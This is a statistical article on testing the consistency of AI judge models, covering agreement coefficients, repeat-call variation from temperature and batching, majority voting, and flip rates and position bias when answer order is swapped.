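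Raw agreement or AC1 may still be informative if nobody acts on individual verdicts. The lopsided judge passed 92.5% of the items both times, so a company that tracks only the overall pass rate would have seen no change. Publishing more than one measure is good practice. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, reports that recent studies with extreme imbalance give AC1 alongside kappa. Publishing the four counts is even better, because readers can then compute whichever coefficient they prefer.

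The tester should choose the main coefficient before collecting data, because they could otherwise report anything from 0.28 to 0.88 for the lopsided table, depending on the coefficient. A minimum acceptable value set for kappa also cannot be used for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that values of the two are not comparable, so the usual verbal labels for kappa do not apply to AC1 either.

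### Why self-agreement calls for pooled frequencies

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi gave the same result in both tables because each judge had the same pass rate in both calls. They differ when the pass rate moves. Suppose a second wording fails 40 items that the first wording passed and never does the reverse:

| | Second wording: pass | Second wording: fail |
|---|---|---|
| First wording: pass | 100 | 40 |
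| First wording: fail | 0 | 60 |

Raw agreement is 80%. The pass rate falls from 70% to 50%, as in the earlier example, so chance agreement is 0.50 for kappa and 0.52 for pi. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 and pi is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.58.

The new wording made the judge stricter, which the test should detect. Cohen's formula uses the pass rate from each wording separately, which gives a lower chance agreement than Scott's and therefore a higher score that partly hides the shift. With two labels, the gap in chance agreement is half the square of the difference between the pass rates, which here is half of 0.2², or 0.02.

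The difference can be much larger. If the pass rate falls from 90% to 50% because the second wording fails 80 items that the first passed, again with no changes in the other direction, raw agreement is 60%, kappa is 0.20 and pi is 0.05. The judge did little better than a random judge with the same overall mix of verdicts, but a reader who saw only the kappa might think it was modestly consistent.

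Cohen's version makes sense for two people, who may have different standards that a researcher wants to set aside. An AI judge should be the same rater throughout, so there is no second standard to set aside. With repeated calls, even the choice of which call counts as the first is arbitrary. Pooling the frequencies fits the claim being tested, that the calls are interchangeable.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched from Cohen's kappa to Scott's pi between versions of the paper and cite theoretical problems with kappa. They had 13 judge models mark answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect and compared the marks with human ones. Llama 3 8B agreed with humans well over 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59. Judges with more than 90% raw agreement sometimes gave a system a total score more than 10 points away from the human score. When pi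 exceeded 0.80, the difference was at most about 5 points. A judge with a low pi could still be useful for ranking systems. Mistral 7B had a pi of 0.66 but ranked the nine systems in almost the same order as humans did.

No agreement coefficient shows the direction in which a judge's verdicts change. Two judges can have the same pi even if one flips its verdicts at random and the other becomes stricter, so the tester should report the pass rate under each condition alongside the coefficient.

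### A judge that gives only one verdict

If a judge passes all 200 items in both calls, kappa, pi and alpha are undefined because their formulas give zero divided by zero. AC1 and Brennan-Prediger both equal 1, since AC1's chance agreement is 0 in this case and Brennan-Prediger's is always 0.5 with two possible verdicts. Neither result is evidence that the judge can tell good texts from bad ones.

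*Whose Safety?* (2026) compared the labels that two models gave to research papers. In one group, all the study's labels were the same by design, which left kappa undefined, so the paper reports raw agreement and AC1 there instead. Those figures reasonably describe the labels, but they can't make a test informative when the judge gives every item the same label. In that case, the tester should report kappa as undefined, give the counts, and rely on altered items that ought to fail. Entering 0 or 1 for the missing value would distort any average over several judges.

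When only one of the two calls gives every item the same label, Cohen's kappa is defined but always 0. Suppose the first wording passes all 200 items and the second passes 190. Observed agreement is 95%, and so is chance agreement, because 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. Scott's pi is slightly negative, at −0.03. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 between human annotators because one of them had given every item in the sample the same label.

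Norman and colleagues ran into the same problem with RewardBench, a benchmark in which every item has a preferred and a rejected answer. The standard software for loading it always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct label is always "A". Kappa cannot measure agreement with a constant label, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement. A judge that picked the right answer in 90% of cases, for example, would also have a chance agreement of 90%. Every judge's kappa was therefore 0.000. Chance agreement had risen, although the researchers attribute the zeros to its collapse. Once they randomized the order for each item, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898, though the judges themselves had not improved.

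### Ordered scales and scores

For scores, a coefficient should take the size of each change into account. Quadratic weights do this by squaring the distance, so a change of one point counts 1 and a change of five points counts 25. The weighted coefficient is:

> 1 − (mean squared change between calls) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

With pooled frequencies, the squared difference expected by chance is twice the variance of all the scores. Suppose a judge repeats half of its scores exactly and changes the other half by one point, so that exact agreement is 50% and the mean squared difference is 0.5. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected squared difference is 2 × 2.25 = 4.5 and the coefficient is 1 − 0.5/4.5 = 0.89. But if the judge gives only 7s and 8s, each half of the time, the variance is 0.25, the expected squared difference is 0.5, and the coefficient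 is 0, which is the value expected from a judge that picks between the two scores at random.

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of judges for legal document search, recommends AC2, the weighted version of AC1, when most scores fall into one category. On a ten-point scale with quadratic weights, AC2 gives the coin-tossing judge about 0.99, and a weighted Brennan-Prediger coefficient gives it 0.97. Both values are high mostly because the formulas count the eight scores that the judge never used. Neither coefficient suits a tester who needs to know whether the difference between a 7 and an 8 means anything.

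Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances gives almost the same result as the pooled formula above. Alpha can also use an ordinal distance, which relies only on the order of the scores, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Haldar and Hockenmaier chose the ordinal version for summaries rated from 1 to 5.

When scores are effectively continuous, for instance because each is an average over several criteria, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the usual choice. It estimates the share of the total variance that lies between items, as opposed to between calls about the same item. For two calls, the one-way version is:

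> ICC = (B − W) / (B + W)

B is the mean square between items, which is twice the variance of the items' average scores. W is the mean square within items, which is half the mean squared change between calls. If the items' average scores have a variance of 2.25 and the mean squared change is 0.5, then B is 4.5, W is 0.25, and the ICC is 0.89.

Several versions of the ICC exist, and the wrong one can hide a shift in scores. Suppose a second wording adds exactly one point to every score, and the scores under each wording have a standard deviation of 1.5. The "consistency" version of the ICC and the Pearson correlation are both 1, because the items keep the same distances from one another. The one-way ICC is 0.80. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, found that researchers commonly compare judges' continuous scores with human ones by Pearson's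 or Spearman's correlation. Neither would reveal the extra point, which could push many texts over a passing mark.

### Does exact match overstate agreement by 34 to 41 points?

The most prominent recent argument for chance correction comes from Norman and colleagues, but part of it fails when the arithmetic is checked. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 items with objectively correct answers from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. In this part of the study, each judge gave one verdict per item, and the researchers compared it with the reference label, usually a human's. They measured agreement using exact match, which is raw agreement, and Cohen's kappa.

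On MT-Bench, exact match exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and its exact match was 0.849. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three balanced labels (A, B and tie). In their account, a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

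With chance agreement at one third, however, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.775. Chance agreement would have to be about 71% for kappa to fall to 0.48. If the judge used each label as often as the humans did, one label would have to make up more than 80% of the verdicts, so the benchmark would be far from balanced.

The likely explanation is that the two measures cover different items. Exact match leaves out every item that the humans called a tie. Norman and colleagues mention no such exclusion for kappa. Zheng and colleagues reported GPT-4's agreement with humans both ways, which makes it possible to test this explanation:

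| MT-Bench votes counted | Agreement | Chance | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including ties | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Only those without ties | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |

The 85% resembles Norman and colleagues' exact match, and the 0.49 resembles their kappa. If they calculated their figures in the same way, about 19 points of the gap come from putting the ties back in and only about 17 from correcting for chance. The comparison is approximate because Zheng and colleagues' second row leaves out ties by either side, while Norman and colleagues' exact match leaves out only human ties.

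The other benchmarks support this reading. The gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the disagreement rate multiplied by chance / (1 − chance). If chance is 50%, the gap should simply equal the disagreement rate. Averaging Norman and colleagues' figures over the 21 judges gives:

| Benchmark | Mean disagreement with labels | Mean gap between exact match and kappa |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 21% | 24 points |
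| RewardBench | 9% | 10 points |
| MT-Bench | 17% | 39 points |

The gaps on JudgeBench and RewardBench are close to the expected size. On MT-Bench, the gap is more than twice the expected size if chance agreement is 50%, and more than four times the expected size if it is one third. MT-Bench is also the benchmark where human ties occur.

Norman and colleagues write that Krippendorff's alpha and kappa coincide for two raters and unordered labels, but the two differ in some of their own results. On MT-Bench, alpha is lower than kappa for all 21 judges, for example 0.418 against 0.435 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On RewardBench, the two match to three decimals. Alpha pools the judge's and the humans' label frequencies, so it falls below kappa when they use the labels at different rates, as would happen if the humans often declared ties and the judges rarely did. On JudgeBench, the largest difference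 is for Qwen 3 8B, 0.257 against 0.289. This judge had the strongest position bias, and kappa probably did not fully reflect that bias.

The paper also states incorrectly that balanced label distributions raise chance agreement. With pooled frequencies, chance agreement is lowest when labels are balanced, at 50% for two labels and 33% for three, and rises as they become less balanced.

Norman and colleagues' recommendation to report a chance-corrected coefficient beside exact match still stands, but this casts doubt on the size of the correction. On MT-Bench, chance probably accounts for 15 to 20 points of it, and the rest comes from comparing a figure that excludes ties with one that includes them. The same mistake is easy to make with self-agreement, for instance by dropping ties from the percentage but leaving them in the table used to compute pi.

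### Choosing a coefficient

When a judge chooses between two answers, chance agreement depends on how the script names them. If X always stands for the same system and that system usually wins, most verdicts are X and pi falls, as it did for the lopsided judge. Since the judge never sees these names, the tester can assign X and Y at random for each item and keep them fixed across calls. Both names then win about equally often, chance agreement is close to 50% when ties are not allowed, and pi, AC1 and Brennan-Prediger are nearly equal. A judge that always picks the first answer scores about −1 on an option swap, because the swap always changes which answer it picks.

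If ties are allowed, the tester can treat the verdicts as three unordered labels or as a scale with the tie in the middle. Haldar and Hockenmaier used the scale on MT-Bench, so a change from one answer to the other counted as a larger disagreement than a change from an answer to a tie. Either choice is defensible if the tester makes it in advance.

| Verdict and condition | Main coefficient | Report beside it |
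|---|---|---|
| Labels, two identical calls | Scott's pi | The table of counts and agreement on each label |
| Labels, three or more identical calls | Fleiss' kappa | Share of items with the same verdict every time |
| Labels, some verdicts missing | Krippendorff's alpha for unordered labels | Number missing, and the range of raw agreement they allow |
| Labels, options reordered or instruction reworded | Scott's pi | Share of each label under both conditions, and flips in each direction |
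| Labels, one of them rare | Scott's pi | Agreement on the rare label; AC1 only as a supplement |
| Labels, only one ever used | None, because pi is undefined | Counts, and results on altered items that should fail |
| Choice between two answers, any condition | Scott's pi on randomly assigned names | Raw agreement; for a swap, how often the judge chose the same place |
| Choice with ties allowed | Krippendorff's alpha, unordered or with the tie in the middle | Changes to and from a tie, separately from reversals |
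| Scores on a short ordered scale | Quadratic-weighted coefficient with pooled frequencies, or alpha with squared distances | Exact agreement, spread of the scores and average shift |
| Continuous or averaged scores | One-way ICC | Average shift and typical size of a change |

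## Asking again with an identical request

When a judge reverses its verdict on the same text and instruction, the cause must be how the software picks words from the model's output, the server's arithmetic, or a change to the model itself. Published estimates of repeat agreement range from poor to nearly perfect, largely because researchers ran their judges with different settings.

### Why the verdict can change

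A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. At temperature 1 the software draws at random according to those probabilities, so if "pass" has a probability of 0.6 and "fail" 0.4, the judge passes the text in about six calls out of ten. Lower temperatures favor the more likely token more strongly. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds of "pass" from 1.5:1 to 2.25:1, which raises its probability to 0.69. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

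That example assumes that the verdict comes first. Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, and two calls can diverge at any word of it. One explanation may start with the summary's clear structure and another with its one doubtful claim. The judge may then be almost certain to answer "pass" after the first explanation and "fail" after the second.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies from a hosted model. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digit. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they can change the verdict when "pass" and "fail" are almost tied. A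 long explanation contains many near-ties, and a different choice at any of them can change the rest of the text.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini as the judge in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. The judge gave different scores to the same texts at temperature 0, even with a fixed seed, which is meant to make random draws repeat. The researchers note that OpenAI's API does not guarantee identical outputs under these settings. Batching is a plausible cause of the variation, but they did not test it.

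### Repeats within minutes and repeats after weeks

Calls made minutes apart mostly measure sampling and rounding, whereas calls made weeks apart also reflect changes the provider has made. Norman and colleagues ran all their evaluations within five weeks in March and April 2026. They call their results a snapshot and leave long-term stability to future work. The other studies in this section did not measure drift either, so their figures cannot predict how well a judge will agree with itself next quarter.

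A tester can separate drift from ordinary variation by calling the judge twice on every item now and twice again later. If the judge passes an item with probability p in the first session and r in the second, the average agreement within sessions exceeds the agreement between them by (p − r)². If two calls agree on 96% of items within each session but on only 90% across sessions, the 6-point difference is drift. That would happen if 6% of the items had gone from a certain pass to a certain fail, or the reverse. With only one call per session, the tester would see 10% of verdicts flip and might blame the provider for all of them.

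### How an average hides near-even items

If a judge passes an item with probability p and the calls are independent, both calls pass it with probability p² and both fail it with probability (1 − p)². The two calls therefore agree with probability:

> p² + (1 − p)²

| Probability of the likelier verdict | Probability that two calls agree |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 52% |
| 0.70 | 58% |
| 0.80 | 68% |
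| 0.90 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% |
| 0.99 | 98% |

If a judge returns "pass" on 60% of calls for an item and "fail" on the rest, two independent calls agree 52% of the time, barely more than two coin flips would. For two calls to agree 95% of the time, the judge must return the same verdict on about 97% of calls. With three possible verdicts, the probability of agreement is the sum of the squares of the verdicts' probabilities.

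Very different judges can have the same average repeat agreement. Suppose one judge always repeats its verdict on 180 of 200 items but chooses at random between two verdicts on the other 20, which makes its verdicts on those 20 useless. Its expected repeat agreement is (180 + 10) / 200 = 95%. Another judge is slightly unsteady on every item, giving its favored verdict 97.4% of the time. Its expected repeat agreement is also about 95%.

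Two calls per item are not enough to tell these judges apart, or to identify all 20 of the first judge's coin-toss items, because the two calls will agree by luck on about ten of them. Ten calls per item would show the difference. The first judge would give mixed answers on practically all of its 20 coin-toss items, often split nearly evenly. The second would give mixed answers on about 46 items, and about 41 of those would split nine to one.

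Yagubyan's data look more like the first judge's. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's calls and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority verdict, but the medians across questions were only 4% and 6%. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Each judge also had eight questions on which more than 20% of its calls differed from the majority.

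Yagubyan takes the average of about 14% to mean that one evaluation in seven would change on a re-run. That understates how often two calls disagree, because either call may be the one that departs from the majority. If 20% of calls on an item depart from the majority, two calls disagree 32% of the time. Leaving ties aside, an average departure of 13.6% means that two calls disagree between 13.6% and 23.5% of the time, depending on how unevenly the departures are spread over the items.

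These figures also include the effect of order, since Yagubyan shuffled the two answers between calls. This matters most for the rerun at temperature 0, with ten calls per question. The average departure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still varied on seven questions. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to batching and rounding but did not test this. If the rerun kept the random order, as its description suggests, the effect of order could be a simpler explanation. A judge with no randomness, but whose recorded verdict depended on the order for seven of the 29 questions, would have an average departure of about 9% over ten shuffled calls, close to the observed 7.9%.

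The scoring half of Yagubyan's experiment avoids this problem because the judges scored each answer alone, 50 times, from 1 to 10. The scores for one answer typically had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are low partly because the answers were deliberately chosen for high quality, so their true scores differed little. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the noise stayed the same, the correlation would be about 0.86.

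### What other studies found

Haldar and Hockenmaier found the lowest repeat agreement. They ran three judges three times each on their own hardware, at temperature 0.6. On 761 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.563 for Qwen 3 32B. Even Qwen returned the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the pairs. Requiring three matching calls is stricter than requiring two, but two of Qwen's runs still agreed, on average, on at most about 74% of the pairs.

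The same judges agreed with themselves more when they labeled news summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the article, with alphas of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, in the same order. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt, or asking the judges to think step by step, changed these values by at most 0.015. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs and found no significant change in alpha. This is expected because alpha averages over pairs of calls, so extra calls make the estimate more precise without making the judge more consistent.

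Norman and colleagues found far higher values at temperature 0. They called 17 judges three to five times per item and computed alpha over the repeated runs. The mean was 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. (The body of the paper gives 0.943 and 0.911 for 16 judges, while the full table lists 17.) If the two answers win about equally often and ties are rare, an alpha of 0.944 means that two calls agree on about 97% of items. These are some of the individual results:

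| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.915 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.896 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.974 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.892 |
| GLM-5 | 0.934 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.868 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.878 |

The differences between the columns suggest that repeat agreement depends on how clear the items are to the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer on more than 95% of JudgeBench items, and they were at least as consistent there as on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct answer on only about two thirds of JudgeBench items, and their alphas were about 0.06 lower than on MT-Bench.

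Qwen 3 8B is an exception. It was correct on only 64.5% of JudgeBench items, yet it had the highest repeat agreement on both benchmarks. Its strong position bias may explain this. If a judge favors one position when it can't tell two answers apart, its decisions will rarely be close as long as the order stays the same.

Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score 200 texts per task ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, a text's scores had an average standard deviation between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the criterion. Averaging over many texts cancels most of this variation, and the 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. The judge could therefore tell strong models from weak ones, but it could not settle every place in the ranking because the intervals were about as wide as the gap between neighboring models.

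### Can 95.5% agreement make chance correction unnecessary?

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, also reported high agreement. They combined 12 models with three prompts and ran each combination five times on 534 items at temperature 0. The judges labeled outputs, for example as harmful or not harmful, or as true or untrue. The lowest raw agreement for any combination was 95.54%. Fleiss' kappa differed so little from raw agreement that Biskupski and Kleber called chance correction unnecessary and reported only percentages.

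This conclusion is defensible for their data. They selected the items so that each label was correct about equally often, and the judges were accurate enough that their verdicts were probably balanced too. Chance agreement would then be about 50%, and the lowest kappa about (0.9554 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.91. A kappa of 0.91 would lead to the same judgment of these models' reliability as 95.5% raw agreement.

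But the conclusion depends on that balance. The same raw agreement means something quite different when one label dominates:

| Share of the commoner label | Chance agreement | Kappa at 95.54% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.91 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.53 |
| 97.5% | 95.1% | 0.09 |

A company that uses such a judge to monitor its chatbot may find that 97.5% of replies are harmless. Raw agreement of 95.5% would then be almost no evidence that the judge responds to the text. Raw agreement might be higher in practice, since most harmless replies are easy to judge, but the company could not tell whether it was good without correcting for chance.

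Biskupski and Kleber also tested judges they had already screened for quality. They started with 37 models and removed those that often broke the output format, judged inaccurately or ran too slowly. The best remaining judge scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure of correctness, which suggests that most items were clear. Even so, with 95.54% agreement, the test could include a group of unstable items. If all the disagreement came from items on which the judge was equally likely to give either verdict, there would be about 48 of them among the 534.

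### Why the estimates differ so much

| Study | Verdict | Temperature | Reasoning and explanation | Judges released | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier, MT-Bench | A, B or tie | 0.6 | Explanation first; two of three judges are reasoning models | 2024–2025 | Alpha 0.27–0.56 |
| Norman and colleagues, MT-Bench | A, B or tie | 0 | Built-in reasoning off or capped where possible | 2024–2026 | Alpha 0.89–0.99 |
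| Yagubyan | A, B or tie | 1, then 0 | No reasoning models | 2024–2025 | 14% of calls off the majority, then 3% and 8%; order mixed in |
| Biskupski and Kleber | Two labels | 0 | Explanation first | 2024–2025 | At least 95.5% raw |

The age of the models explains little of the difference in alpha. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 on MT-Bench in Norman and colleagues' study, while the larger Qwen 3 32B had 0.563 in Haldar and Hockenmaier's. Llama 3.3 70B had 0.954 in the first study, and the slightly older Llama 3.1 70B had 0.265 in the second. Newer models were not always steadier within a single study either, as GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, was steadier than GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, on both benchmarks.

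The verdict format can't account for the gap on MT-Bench, because both teams allowed ties. Two-label verdicts may have helped Biskupski and Kleber's judges, since without ties a verdict has one fewer way to change. Built-in reasoning is not the main cause, because Llama 3.1, the least consistent of Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges, is the only one of them that lacks it. Writing an explanation before the verdict can't be the whole cause either, since Biskupski and Kleber's judges also did this.

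Temperature is the most likely main cause. Haldar and Hockenmaier also ran their judges with sampling turned off, which they describe as a way to get the same output every time, so they treated sampling as the only source of variation on their own hardware. In Yagubyan's results, departures from the majority fell by 79% for one judge and 43% for the other when the temperature dropped from 1 to 0, and order probably caused some of the remaining departures. A long explanation probably adds to the effect of temperature because sampling can vary more words.

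A precise figure for the effect of temperature is harder to find. Norman and colleagues write that judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. They cite two papers for this, but Haldar and Hockenmaier, who wrote one of them, did not test temperature 1 or report any such rates.

A tester should therefore not rely on a published study's repeat agreement, even for the same model, if the study's settings or items differ from the tester's own. The newest judges in these four studies date from March 2026, so the figures also aren't direct evidence about later models.

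### What majority voting repairs

If single calls vary, the tester can call the judge several times and keep the most frequent verdict. How well this works depends on how close the decision is. This table shows how often a vote recovers the verdict that the judge would give most often over endless calls:

| Probability of the likelier verdict | 1 call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 11 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
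| 0.55 | 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote of five calls gives a stable verdict on most items where the judge clearly favors one answer. If each call has a 0.80 chance of returning the likelier verdict, two single calls agree 68% of the time, while two separate five-call votes agree 89% of the time. At 0.55, even eleven calls help very little. Two eleven-call votes would agree 54% of the time, against 50.5% for single calls, and a vote would need about 270 calls to return the likelier verdict 95% of the time.

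To estimate from data how many calls are needed, Yagubyan repeatedly drew subsets of the 50 calls for each question and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50. One call matched 86.6% of the time on average, three calls about 90%, and eleven calls 95%. By the formula, eleven calls reach 95% on an item where the judge favors one verdict about 73% of the time.

But few questions were like that. On the 14 easier questions, where less than 10% of calls departed from the majority, three calls were enough for 95%. On the 15 harder ones, reaching 90% took 15 calls, and even 50 calls did not reach 95%. The average departure on these harder questions was 23.6%, and if each had that rate, nine calls would reach 95%. Many more are needed because some questions were close to an even split, where extra calls hardly help. Eleven calls is therefore far more than most items need, but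 far too few for the rest.

The majority of 50 calls is also an uncertain reference for close questions. If the judge gives one verdict 55% of the time, the majority of 50 calls matches that verdict only about three times in four. Yagubyan recommends at least ten calls at temperature 0, but the estimate comes from calls at temperature 1, where verdicts varied much more.

Voting also needs variation to work with. If a judge at temperature 0 returns the same text every time, five calls carry no more information than one. Haldar and Hockenmaier's results allow a comparison of the two approaches on the news summaries. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of consistent and inconsistent summaries that the judge labels correctly:

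| Judge | One sampled run, mean and standard deviation | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off harms performance, but their evidence is weak because the losses compared with one sampled run are 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the standard deviation between runs. The evidence that voting helps is stronger, since the vote beat the best of the three single runs for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3. But more votes cannot correct an error that the judge makes in most of its calls, and will only make that error more consistent.

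Extra calls are often more useful for finding the close items than for forcing a verdict on them. If the judge is equally likely to give either verdict on each of 20 items, five calls per item will be unanimous on only about one of them. A tester could accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a person, or record them as undecided. Some of those reviews will be unnecessary, because even when the judge has a 0.90 probability of giving one verdict, five calls will disagree about 41% of the time.

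A judge that decides by a vote over several calls needs its own test of repeat agreement, separate from the test for a single call. For a vote of five, the test takes ten calls per item, split into two sets of five, and compares the two voted verdicts. Comparing individual calls would make the voting judge look less consistent than it is.

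## Swapping the order of the options

Swapping the options gives both a flip rate and a position bias, but studies often report only one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that three small judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of 1,120 pairs when the options were swapped. The paper calls this figure positional bias, but it is a flip rate, which can be high even for a judge that favors neither position.

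### Two answers in both orders

After the script translates the letters into names, the tester separates the pairs whose winner changed into those where the judge chose the option shown first both times and those where it chose the option shown second both times. The tester counts changes to or from a tie separately.

Swapping two answers changes their labels as well as their positions, because the answer that was "A" becomes "B". To separate the two effects, Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in their prompt. Claude-v1 had favored the first answer in 75.0% of cases. After the renaming, it favored the first in 11.2% and the second in 28.7%, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results hardly changed. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that eight models together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time, and that labels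 with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced this preference by 4 to 7 points. A tester can separate the effects of label and position by labeling the first answer "B" in half of the calls.

Some judges return a graded preference instead of a winner. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures their order effect by the absolute and squared differences between the judgments made in the two orders. Leaving out the written reasoning always lowered the squared difference, even where it raised the absolute one, meaning that extreme reversals became rarer.

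### Flip rate and position bias

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs in both orders and may not declare a tie:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Wins for the first place |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins both times | 164 | 164 |
| First place wins both times | 30 | 60 |
| Second place wins both times | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 224 of 400 calls |

The flip rate is 36/200, or 18%. The judge picks the option in first position in 224 of 400 calls, or 56%, so the position bias, the distance of that share from an even split, is 0.06. If 18 of the 36 flips had favored the first position and 18 the second, the flip rate would be the same but the position bias would be zero.

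A pair that keeps its winner always gives each place one win, so only flips can create a bias. For n pairs without ties:

> flip rate = (flips to first + flips to second) / n
>
> position bias = |flips to first − flips to second| / 2n

The difference between two counts cannot exceed their sum, so the bias is at most half the flip rate, which is 0.09 in the example. It reaches that limit when every flip favors the same position. To check whether an uneven split could be due to chance, the tester needs only the flips. A fair coin tossed 36 times would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 6 less than once in 10,000 trials.

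In a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 judges, none newer than 2024, on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software development benchmark. Their measure of direction, preference fairness, simplifies to flips to second minus flips to first, divided by the number of pairs, which is twice the position bias. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo both changed their winner on 30% of MT-Bench pairs. Opus scored 0.22 (a position bias of 0.11), which means that about 26% of all pairs flipped to second and 4% to first. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.06 (a position bias of 0.03), or about 18% and 12%.

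### Subtracting the flips that re-rolling would cause

Some of these pairs would have changed their winner even if the order had stayed the same. For a single pair, let p be the probability that the judge picks X when X stands first, and q the probability that it picks X when X stands second. A swap changes the winner with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). A re-roll changes it with probability 2p(1 − p) in one order and 2q(1 − q) in the other. Subtracting the average of the two re-roll figures from the swap figure leaves:

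> (p − q)²

The tester subtracts the average re-roll flip rate of the two orders from the swap flip rate. The difference is zero if order has no effect on the pair. If re-rolls change 4% of winners in the baseline order and 8% in the swapped order, the 18% swap flip rate includes about 6 points of repeat noise, and order accounts for the other 12. A tester who repeated only the baseline request would subtract 4 points and attribute 14 to order. This is a good reason to add a re-roll of the swapped request, which the five-call layout leaves out.

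Position bias needs no such correction, because its expected value is the average of (p − q)/2 over all pairs and re-roll noise favors neither position.

GPT-4's results in the study by Shi and colleagues show how much the correction can matter. Its flip rate on MT-Bench was 18%, with almost no bias. The researchers also sent a sample of requests three times each at temperature 1, and the most frequent verdict for each request made up 97% of its calls on average. With two options, that implies that 9% of the requests got a split result and that two identical calls disagree about 6% of the time. Repeat noise would then explain about a third of the flips.

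### Judges that are stable but biased

Norman and colleagues found a mean flip rate of 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench across 17 judges. These are some of their results, with the limit that would apply to the bias if there were no ties:

| Judge | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Half of the MT-Bench flip rate | Published bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.367 | 0.189 | 0.095 | 0.192 |
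| Minimax M2.7 | 0.156 | 0.181 | 0.091 | 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.196 | 0.137 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.380 | 0.127 | 0.064 | 0.047 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.219 | 0.122 | 0.061 | 0.125 |
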